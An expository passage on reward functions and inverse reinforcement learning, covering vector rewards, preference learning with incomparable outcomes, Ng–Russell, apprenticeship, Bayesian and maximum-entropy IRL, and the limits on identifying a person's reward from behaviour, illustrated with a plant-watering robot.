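Silver and colleagues claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that the claim about risk is false for Markov rewards. Silver and colleagues can answer that the environment supplies the reward and may track the running total even if the agent doesn't. This answer covers every goal with a utility function on histories, but not strict priorities or rules based on the worse of two expected scores. Silver and colleagues also suggest that an agent with a scalar reward could develop several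 internal objectives, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that designing the separate objectives directly is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them itself.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, determined how much vector rewards add when the goal is a set of acceptable policies. The designer sets a minimum for each entry of the vector, and a policy is acceptable if its expected return in every entry reaches the minimum. Miura's example solves the problem of the two plants, where the robot should always feed one and never the other. Feeding earns (0, 0), not feeding earns (1, −1), and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of missed feedings must lie between 2 and 8. With a discount of 0.9, that number is 0 for feeding both plants, 10 for feeding neither, and about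 4.7 or 5.3 for feeding exactly one.

In general, Miura proves that suitable vectors exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is an average of the acceptable policies' measures. Using a single reward with a minimum also requires that no average of the acceptable policies' measures equals an average of the unacceptable policies' measures. If all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, a suitable vector exists, though it may need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies.

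But no vector of Markov rewards can exclude a robot that tosses a coin at every visit, because its occupancy measure is the average of those of the two acceptable policies. The scalar reward does exclude it if the state records the previous visit. Miura's vectors also separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without ranking them, and Bowling and colleagues note that the added expressiveness comes from violating at least one of their axioms.

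Someone who keeps the objectives separate still has to find out what they are. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn them from a person's comparisons of histories. Most such methods either make the person choose one of two histories or discard the pair if she can't. Drago and colleagues let her answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or she can't compare them. They treat the last answer as evidence that the objectives conflict, which fits the theories of incomplete preferences that replace one utility function with several.

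The model gives each answer a score that depends on how much the two histories differ on each objective. The scores for preferring one history depend on the sum of the differences, and the score for "can't compare" depends on their spread. Suppose there are two objectives, the score for "equally good" is fixed at 1, the sensitivity to conflict is 1, and there is no built-in tendency to answer "can't compare". If the first history is better by 4 on both objectives, the model predicts that the person will prefer it about 94% of the time. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the model predicts that the person will answer "can't compare" about 98% of the time.

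Allowing this answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles clear preferences, ties and conflicts sensibly gives a convex fitting problem. Without convexity, a program that keeps improving its fit may get stuck at a poor one. Drago and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are. Even with enough data, their method usually leaves a set of policies, none of which is beaten on every objective by another, and someone still has to choose between them.

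## Inferring one person's reward from behaviour

Even if a Markov reward can express a principal's goal, someone still has to find that reward. The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues requires her to compare lotteries over histories, which few people could do reliably. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from her behaviour.

When this works, the machine has a definite reward to maximize for her. There is good evidence that IRL is useful, but its successes support the reward hypothesis much less than they seem to, even though each person whose behaviour fits a reward looks like another person whose goal is a reward.

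### Where the idea comes from

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices, an approach economists now call revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had bananas for the same money, she reveals that she likes apples at least as much. If she later buys bananas when apples were just as affordable, no strict ranking of the two fits both choices, so her behaviour can also count against the theory that she chooses by such a ranking.

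Structural estimation extends this idea to decisions with delayed consequences. In 1987 the economist John Rust studied the replacement of city bus engines. Keeping an old engine saves money today but risks higher costs later, and Rust looked for the costs that best explained the replacements as a sensible long-term plan. Engine prices had hardly changed, so he couldn't tell directly from past purchases how demand would respond to a new price, but he could predict it from the estimated costs.

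*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a more recent example. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists similar problems, such as using doctors' treatment decisions to infer how they weigh risks against benefits.

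According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), economists try to recover people's objectives from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the economists' problem into machine learning in 1998.

One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that people often can't write down the reward for something they do well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted they could weight each of these correctly.

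Abbeel and Ng justify inferring the driver's reward, instead of just copying the driver, on the grounds that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the plant owner waters on Mondays and Thursdays because that is when her soil dries out. In a hotter room, a robot that copies her timetable will let the plant dry out, but a robot that has learned to value moist soil will water more often.

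Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that supports this. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained to imitate the demonstrator failed completely. The ant could develop a new crawling gait when it was given a reward learned by a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the environment.

### Ng and Russell's condition

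Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their condition assumes that we know the person's policy π, the discount γ and the transition probabilities, and that the reward depends only on the state.

- R is a column of numbers, the reward for each state.
- P_π is a matrix. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of going from state s to state s′ under the policy π.
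- P_a is the same kind of matrix for someone who takes the action a in every state.
- I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

Let V be the column of expected returns from each state under π. The expected return from a state is its reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. This rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

Now suppose the person takes the action a once and then goes back to π. Her reward today depends only on today's state, so the change affects only what comes next. Following π gives her an expected future return of P_πV, and taking a gives her P_aV (both discounted by the same γ). A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of this kind would help in any state. So P_πV must be at least as large as P_aV in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives

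(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves the condition by the same route.

For example, suppose there are two states, two actions ("stay" and "move") and a discount of 0.9. The person moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. Staying in state 2 forever is worth V₂ = R₂/(1 − 0.9) = 10R₂, so starting from state 1 is worth V₁ = R₁ + 0.9 × 10R₂ = R₁ + 9R₂.

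In state 1, she could stay instead of moving. Moving is at least as good if V₂ ≥ V₁, that is, if 10R₂ ≥ R₁ + 9R₂, or R₂ ≥ R₁. In state 2, she could move back to state 1 instead of staying, and staying is at least as good under the same condition. So her behaviour is optimal exactly when R₂ ≥ R₁.

This is what we would expect, but it leaves infinitely many rewards to choose from, including 0 for both states. Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

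Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the two ideas behind it. The chosen reward should make the person's action much better than the next best one, and it should be simple, with few states that earn anything. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking the action a in state s and following π afterwards. The rule is to maximize

Σₛ [Q(s, π(s)) − the highest Q(s, a) for any other action a] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

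subject to the condition above and a limit on the size of each reward. Without the limit, multiplying all the rewards by a large number could make the differences as large as we like. The designer chooses λ, the penalty for large rewards. Since everything is linear in the rewards or easy to rewrite that way, a computer can solve the problem by linear programming.

In the two-state example, the difference is 0.9(R₂ − R₁) in each state, so the rule maximizes 1.8(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and λ is below 1.8, the answer is R₁ = −1 and R₂ = 1. If λ is above 1.8, both rewards are 0. The equal and opposite rewards in the first case come from the rule, since the person never showed that she dislikes state 1 as much as she likes state 2.

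Ng and Russell also gave a method for when we have only recordings of the person's behaviour. It repeatedly looks for a reward on which she does better than a list of other policies, then adds the best policy for that reward to the list. They tested their algorithms on simple problems. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the version for an unknown environment as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

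A more basic difficulty is that Ng and Russell assume the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person in state 1 usually moves but sometimes stays. Under this assumption, both actions must be optimal, so R₁ and R₂ must be equal. A few mistakes would therefore make a clear preference look like indifference.

### Matching what the person achieves

Abbeel and Ng assume that the person is trying to maximize a reward but may not succeed. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as being in the right-hand lane or colliding with another car. Call the features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the unknown weights w₁, w₂ and so on. If μᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i under a policy, the policy's expected return is

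w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

So two policies with the same feature totals have the same return, whatever the weights. If the plant owner cares only about moist days and waterings, a robot that matches her discounted totals of both does exactly as well as she does by her own standards, even if it hasn't learned how much she values a moist day.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights on which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights. Once even the widest margin is small, some mixture of the policies comes close to the person's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights the algorithm finds may not be the person's own.

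They also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With ten features and a discount of 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10, and about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of coming within 1 of the expert's return. This is a worst-case guarantee. In their experiments on simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells, the method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never got there.

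In Abbeel and Ng's best-known experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The chosen policy imitated the style in all five cases. The inferred reward gave collisions a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. But nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng could judge the result only by comparing behaviour.

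### Bayesian inference

In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian IRL. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it as the person acts. In this model, she is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes errs. The probability that she takes the action a in state s is

exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b)),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum covers every available action b. The number α measures her reliability. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she becomes more certain to choose the best action.

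Suppose the machine's prior assigns equal probability to two rewards in the two-state example. One gives 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, and the other does the reverse. Under either reward, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the worse one. With α = 1, she takes the better action about 71% of the time.

If she moves from state 1 to state 2, the odds that she values state 2 rise from even to about 2.5 to 1. If she then stays there four times, the odds reach about 90 to 1. One slip back to state 1 would divide those odds by 2.5, but her preference would still be clear. Under Ng and Russell's condition, a slip can't simply lower the odds like this.

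Bayesian IRL also makes the rule for choosing between rewards explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's rule corresponds to picking the most probable reward if we start from the belief that most rewards are probably close to zero. Someone who finds that belief implausible can start from a different one.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the person's feature totals. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, whose actions are as unpredictable as those totals allow, because any more predictable policy would add assumptions that the data don't support.

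This leads to a formula for the probability of each action:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

Here s′ is the next state, and V accounts for all the ways she might continue, not just the best one. To fit the weights, a program compares her feature totals with those the model predicts. If she collects more of a feature than predicted, the program raises that feature's weight. It stops when the totals agree. The resulting weights are the ones that make her recorded actions most probable.

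If actions have deterministic results and rewards are not discounted, the probability of each history is proportional to the exponential of its return. Suppose someone has three routes home, with returns of 3, 2 and 2. The model predicts that she will take the best one about 58% of the time and each of the others about 21% of the time.

This model and the Bayesian one can lead us to infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Suppose the left turn at a junction leads to one route and the right turn leads to a fork with two. If all three routes are equally good, the Bayesian model (with α = 1) predicts a left turn half the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route the same probability, so it predicts a left turn one time in three. If someone turns left half the time, we would therefore infer no preference under the Bayesian model, but under the maximum-entropy model we would infer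 that the left route's reward is about 0.69 higher than the others'.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues tested an early version on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. The figure may instead measure the average overlap between predicted and actual routes, which would be an easier test than predicting whole routes. Either way, the learned reward helped predict new trips.

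Economists already had the maximum-entropy formula. Rawat and Rust explain that structural estimation leads to nearly the same model from different assumptions about the person. It assumes that she always takes the best action, but that the observer can't see all her reasons. For example, a bus manager might hear an odd noise that never appears in the records. If these hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her actions look random to the economist, with the probabilities given by the formula.

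In the machine-learning version, she values unpredictability for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why she would. But if the two accounts predict the same probabilities, we cannot tell from her behaviour, however much we record, which one describes what she is trying to do, even if the formula is accurate.

### Learning with the person's help

In all these methods, the person behaves as if nobody were learning from her. Cooperative IRL (2016) treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because the machine does better if it knows more about the reward, it has a reason to watch her or ask questions, and she has a reason to teach it.

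Teaching a task can differ from doing it well. Suppose the owner values each watering of her fern at 0.55 and each watering of her orchid at 0.45. Before she goes on holiday, she can water the fern twice, the orchid twice, or each once. While she is away, the robot can water one plant ten times or each plant six times.

On her own, she would water the fern twice, for a reward of 1.1 instead of the 1 she would get from watering each plant once. But a robot that saw this might reasonably conclude that she cares much more about the fern, and water it ten times. That would add 5.5, for a total of 6.6. If she waters each plant once, and the robot understands that she is teaching it, it can infer that she values them about equally. It then waters each plant six times, which adds 6, for a total of 7. A robot that assumed she was only doing the task would mistake her second plan for a small error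 and draw the wrong conclusion about her values.

People can also teach by judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Rawat and Rust mention two tasks from Christiano and colleagues (2017), cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody has an obvious reward function. A person who can't write the reward, or even control the robot, may still be able to watch two short clips and say which she prefers. The usual model of her answers is the Bradley–Terry formula. If G(h) is the return of the history h under some candidate reward, the probability that she prefers h₁ to h₂ is

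exp(G(h₁)) / [exp(G(h₁)) + exp(G(h₂))].

A program then searches for the reward that makes her answers most probable. If she prefers one clip to another three times out of four, the best-fitting difference between their returns is log 3, or about 1.1.

This formula infers the gaps in value between options from how consistently she chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles. Suppose she chooses chocolate over an apple 60% of the time and an apple over a banana 99% of the time. If chocolate is worth 1 and a banana is worth 0, the formula gives the apple a value of about 0.92. The gambles in the earlier fruit example gave it a utility of 0.7. Both values put the foods in the same order, but they imply different preferences between some gambles. Using the fitted reward to choose between uncertain results therefore assumes that the two scales match.

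In an early experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between pairs of clips to train agents to play Atari games. The agents never saw the game's score, but many learned to play well. In some games they did better than agents trained on the score.

### Reward inference in 2025 and 2026

The best-known current use is in language models. People compare two responses to the same request, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Rawat's survey of reinforcement learning's practical uses covers this kind of training, alongside recommendations and pricing.

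IRL from demonstrations is also used in practice. The largest real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a project with Google Maps, published in 2024. It estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust also quote a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, which reports great success in using rewards learned from expert demonstrations to guide self-driving vehicles in new surroundings.

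Lee and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to people reading serial fiction. At the end of each episode, a reader can pay to continue or stop. They set the reward for stopping to 0 and used a neural network to learn the reward for continuing from the text of the episodes. When they simulated different prices, they found that making the weaker episodes free could increase later purchases by readers willing to pay a lot, because it helped those readers reach the better episodes.

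### Why a good fit doesn't show that the goal is a reward

All these methods assume that a reward function exists and then estimate it. If a person's goal can't be expressed as a reward function, the methods will still produce the one that best fits the person's behaviour, and it may fit perfectly.

Rawat and Rust's reason is that, for any memoryless policy that gives every action some chance, the reward R(s, a) = log π(a | s) fits perfectly under the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the owner rolls a die each morning and waters moist soil only if she rolls a six. Her reward for watering moist soil is then log(1/6), or about −1.8, and her reward for waiting is log(5/6), or about −0.2. The exponentials of these rewards are the original probabilities, which add up to 1, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0 and the future makes no difference to her choice. The fit would be perfect whatever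 her reason for rolling the die, even if she had none. The ±1 reward likewise fits a policy that never randomizes.

A good fit is more informative if the researcher restricts the reward in advance, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features. Behaviour can then contradict the model, much as a shopper's choices can contradict a ranking. If the model succeeds on new data, as it did with the taxi drivers, the reward is a useful summary of what people do, though it may not fully describe their goals.

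Suppose an owner runs experiments in which she wants to feed one of two identical plants and never the other. No Markov reward on the original states expresses this goal. If she always feeds the left plant, a robot watching her can infer a reward of +1 for feeding the left plant and +1 for not feeding the right one, which fits everything she does. The robot could then take over from her without any sign of a problem. But if a visitor fed the right plant just before a new experiment began, the owner would switch to feeding only that plant, while the robot would still feed the left one and ruin the experiment.

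## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward function

The owner who runs experiments on her plants has no Markov reward for the robot to find. But even if a person has one, watching her may not reveal it. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, she may make mistakes that the robot doesn't recognize, and the robot's model of how she chooses may be slightly wrong.

### Different rewards, same best policy

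Suppose the owner always acts optimally, and the robot knows her policy, her discount and the environment exactly. A reward of 0 for everything still fits her behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number scales every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for going from s to the next state s′ by

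R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Along a history that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and with finitely many states and γ below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing. So every endless history that starts in s₀ loses exactly Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so all policies lose the same amount and their order stays the same. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it works in every environment with the same discount. (If the task can end, the final states need a potential of 0.)

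For example, suppose the discount is 0.9 and the plant owner's original rewards are 2 for a day that starts with moist soil and −1 for each watering. Suppose also that moist soil has a potential of 10 and dry soil has a potential of 0.

| Soil and action | Original reward | Average reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, water | −1 | 8 |
| Dry, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Moist, water | 1 | 0 |
| Moist, wait | 2 | −1.25 |

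Both columns have the same best policy, which is to water dry soil and leave moist soil alone, even though the last column seems to describe someone who loves watering dry soil and mildly dislikes having moist soil.

Slips make her behaviour more informative. Under the maximum-entropy model, a reward of 0 fits only someone who chooses completely at random. If we know how noisy she is, the frequency of her slips also reveals the scale of her rewards. Shaping remains, though. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards which fit a policy π under this model, with the noise set to 1, are exactly

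R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can assign any number to each state. The reward log π, which fits perfectly whatever her reasons, is the case where v is 0. Counting also shows that something must stay unknown. The plant robot needs four rewards, but the owner's policy supplies only two independent numbers, her chance of watering dry soil and her chance of watering moist soil.

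Recent work extends this result without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite environments to much more general ones, where rewards for things the person never does are also unknown. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that picks out one of the rewards that fit, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among them with priors that favour rewards of a simple form. Both methods give the machine a definite answer, but that answer depends on the constraint or prior as well as the behaviour.

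The owner's preferences over lotteries of finite histories would reveal more about her reward than her behaviour does, since they leave only its scale unknown, as in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Potential-based shaping with potential Φ changes the return of a finite history by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the history stops. She can tell us how she compares histories that stop in different places, but we can't infer this from how she looks after the plant, because it always needs care and so its history never stops.

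### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with unlimited data of several kinds.

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Everything except which actions are optimal |
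| How often a noisy person takes each action | Shaping and redistribution |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | Scale, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy choices between complete histories | The same, except for scale |
| Noisy choices between pieces of history of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |

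Redistribution is possible when a reward can depend on the next state. When the owner leaves moist soil alone, it may stay moist or dry out. We can raise the reward for one result and lower it for the other without changing her behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same.

The last kind of data is so informative because she can compare a single step with no step. If her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, we can work out the step's reward from how often she chooses it.

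We would learn less from the choices of a person who never made mistakes. Her choices would show which history she prefers but not by how much, and in some environments we could change her rewards in any way that preserved their order and kept zero at zero without changing what she chose. The same problem arises when we rank chocolate, apples and bananas without gambles. Noisy choices show how much better one history is only if the person's mistakes follow the formula exactly, which is a strong assumption.

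The ambiguity often doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough if the reward is only used to find an optimal policy for the same environment, though error-free comparisons sometimes aren't. Some uses also depend on how the reward ranks the other policies. Shaping preserves that ranking, but a reward that only makes the right actions optimal may not.

### A reward that fits in one room and fails in the next

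Suppose the robot has learned the shaped rewards in the table, stored as one number for each soil state and action. They fit everything the owner does. The robot then moves to a room where the watering nozzle points the wrong way, so the water misses the pot and dry soil stays dry.

By the owner's standards, the robot should stop watering, since each attempt reduces the reward by 1 and achieves nothing. But the learned reward for watering dry soil is still 8, so the robot will spray the floor every day for as long as the plant is dry.

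The reward of 8 includes a bonus of 9 for reaching moist soil, because watering always made the soil moist in the first room. If the reward also depended on the next state, and the robot had learned the shaping formula itself, it would get no bonus when the soil stayed dry. But the robot never saw watered soil stay dry, so its data do not constrain the reward for that transition.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the two environments, any number can be chosen for that state and action, and some reward function will fit the behaviour in the first environment perfectly while having the chosen numbers as its average rewards in the second. For each such state and action, the rewards for the possible next states must have the original average under the old probabilities and the chosen number as their average under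 the new ones. These two equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

This theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, but the nozzle example shows that shaping alone can cause problems even without such rewards. These problems undermine the main reason for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour, which was the expectation that a reward would carry over to new situations.

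### Watching the person in several environments

Suppose we also watch the owner in the room with the faulty nozzle. Nothing she does there affects the soil, so only the immediate rewards can influence her choice. Under the maximum-entropy model, she waters about 27% of the time, because watering is worth 1 less than waiting. Under the shaped rewards, she would water dry soil more than 99.9% of the time, so a few days of watching are enough to rule those rewards out.

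Her behaviour in the two rooms together determines all four rewards, up to the same constant added to each. The second room shows how much reward she loses by watering. In the first room she waters dry soil far more often than she would if that loss were her only consideration, and the difference shows how much she values moist soil.

Cao and colleagues proved that this works for any two environments that differ enough, or for two discounts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when it fails. If we could shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and end up with the same reward, then behaviour in the two environments can't separate it from the original. (Constant potentials don't count, since they only add a constant to the rewards.)

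Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states there are 2n unknown values, one for each state in each environment. Every state and action gives one linear equation between them, because both environments must have the same reward. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent, that is, when the matrix with a row of blocks

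[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

for each action a has rank 2n − 1. Here T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for a in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discounts. The two rooms pass, with a rank of 3.

If only the discount differs, identifying the reward requires actions with sufficiently varied effects. The plant example also meets this condition, but varying the discount is hard with one principal, who would have to become more or less patient without changing her goal. Watching her in different surroundings is more realistic, and Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as her environment changes over time.

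A deadline can also help identify the rewards. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the rewards don't change over time and we know what the final state is worth. For the plant, many two-day trials starting from dry soil would be enough. On the second day only the immediate rewards matter, as with the faulty nozzle, and her choices on the first day show how she weighs them against future rewards.

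A second environment also lets us test the model. Some reward always fits the behaviour in one environment, but by Cao and colleagues' theorem there may be no reward that fits the behaviour in two. The two rooms give us four probabilities that depend on only three differences between rewards, so a fit isn't guaranteed. If no reward fits, something in the model is wrong, though we can't tell what from the failure alone.

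Some parts of a reward function can't be identified from behaviour, however many environments we observe. Suppose the landlord controls the temperature of the owner's flat. The owner may hate the cold, but if nothing she does affects the temperature, her choices won't show it. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward is never fully identifiable when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. This does no harm while the landlord controls the heating, but if the robot later gets control of it, its learned reward won't help it choose a temperature.

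The machine may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the person's behaviour in the first two environments will give optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching the person there would not rule out any more rewards. In one experiment, simulated agents crossed a grid in winds they couldn't control. After watching four agents in different wind conditions, the researchers could train an optimal agent for other winds without identifying the reward. When the exact reward in a game can't be identified, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly looks for one that leads to approximately the same best responses.

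Restricting the form of the reward function also helps. In a simulation of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the reward wasn't identifiable from behaviour in two environments. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. But all these agents behaved as the model assumed, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't.

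### When we don't know how the person makes mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that has no model of how a person chooses. They call the mapping from her reward to her policy a planner. A perfectly rational planner turns any reward into an optimal policy, while a human planner includes the effects of her forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. The machine observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

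The plant owner waters dry soil and leaves moist soil alone. She may want a healthy plant and plan well, want a dead plant but always do what is worst by her own standards, or want nothing and water dry soil by reflex. If a planner p and a reward R produce her policy, then so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces her policy fits every reward.

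Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because these explanations match her behaviour in all of them. Asking her what she wants doesn't settle it either, because her answer is just another action, and a person who gets everything wrong would also answer wrongly.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward. A machine that can't rule out any reward therefore can't rule out regret that large.

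### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't identify the right one, even though the story about the incompetent plant-killer seems absurdly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

If a planner and a reward explain her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy. Adding one short line to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The reflex explanation is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation with the opposite reward needs only two extra minus signs.

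The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one anchoring experiment, getting people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

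This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable explanation. We can prove that the bad explanations are among the simplest if operations such as reversing a sign are short in the programming language. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Counting a program's running time still leaves the reflex explanation near the top. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the reflex explanation, but we could still meet that requirement by using it in half of the states and a made-up reward in the other half.

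### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational.

The theorem shows that we need such assumptions, but some are hardly controversial, such as the assumption that the owner isn't trying to kill her plant. Cases are difficult when several explanations are plausible. For example, someone who keeps smoking and saying that she wants to stop may lack self-control, or she may enjoy smoking and say what her doctor wants to hear.

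A researcher can build known biases into a model of how people choose. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with two such biases, short-sighted planning and a tendency to reverse preferences as a reward gets closer. Suppose a woman takes a long way home to avoid a bakery, but buys a pastry whenever she has to walk past it. This kind of reversal can explain both actions, but we still have to decide which one shows what she really wants. Most people would probably say the detour.

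Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. The starting point is a normative assumption, but a weaker one than assuming all her errors are random.

Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could also help show what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but we could tell which she had if we could see whether she was calculating odds from the cards or reading Bob's manner. With a computer program, we might look at the code. With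 a person, we would have to know which brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob, and finding that out also requires assumptions.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Most applications of inverse reinforcement learning assume a planner, usually an optimal or a noisy one. This assumption is never quite true, so Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors each of the standard models can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies how far the inferred reward can end up from the true one, especially when there are small errors in the observed policy or in the model's parameters.

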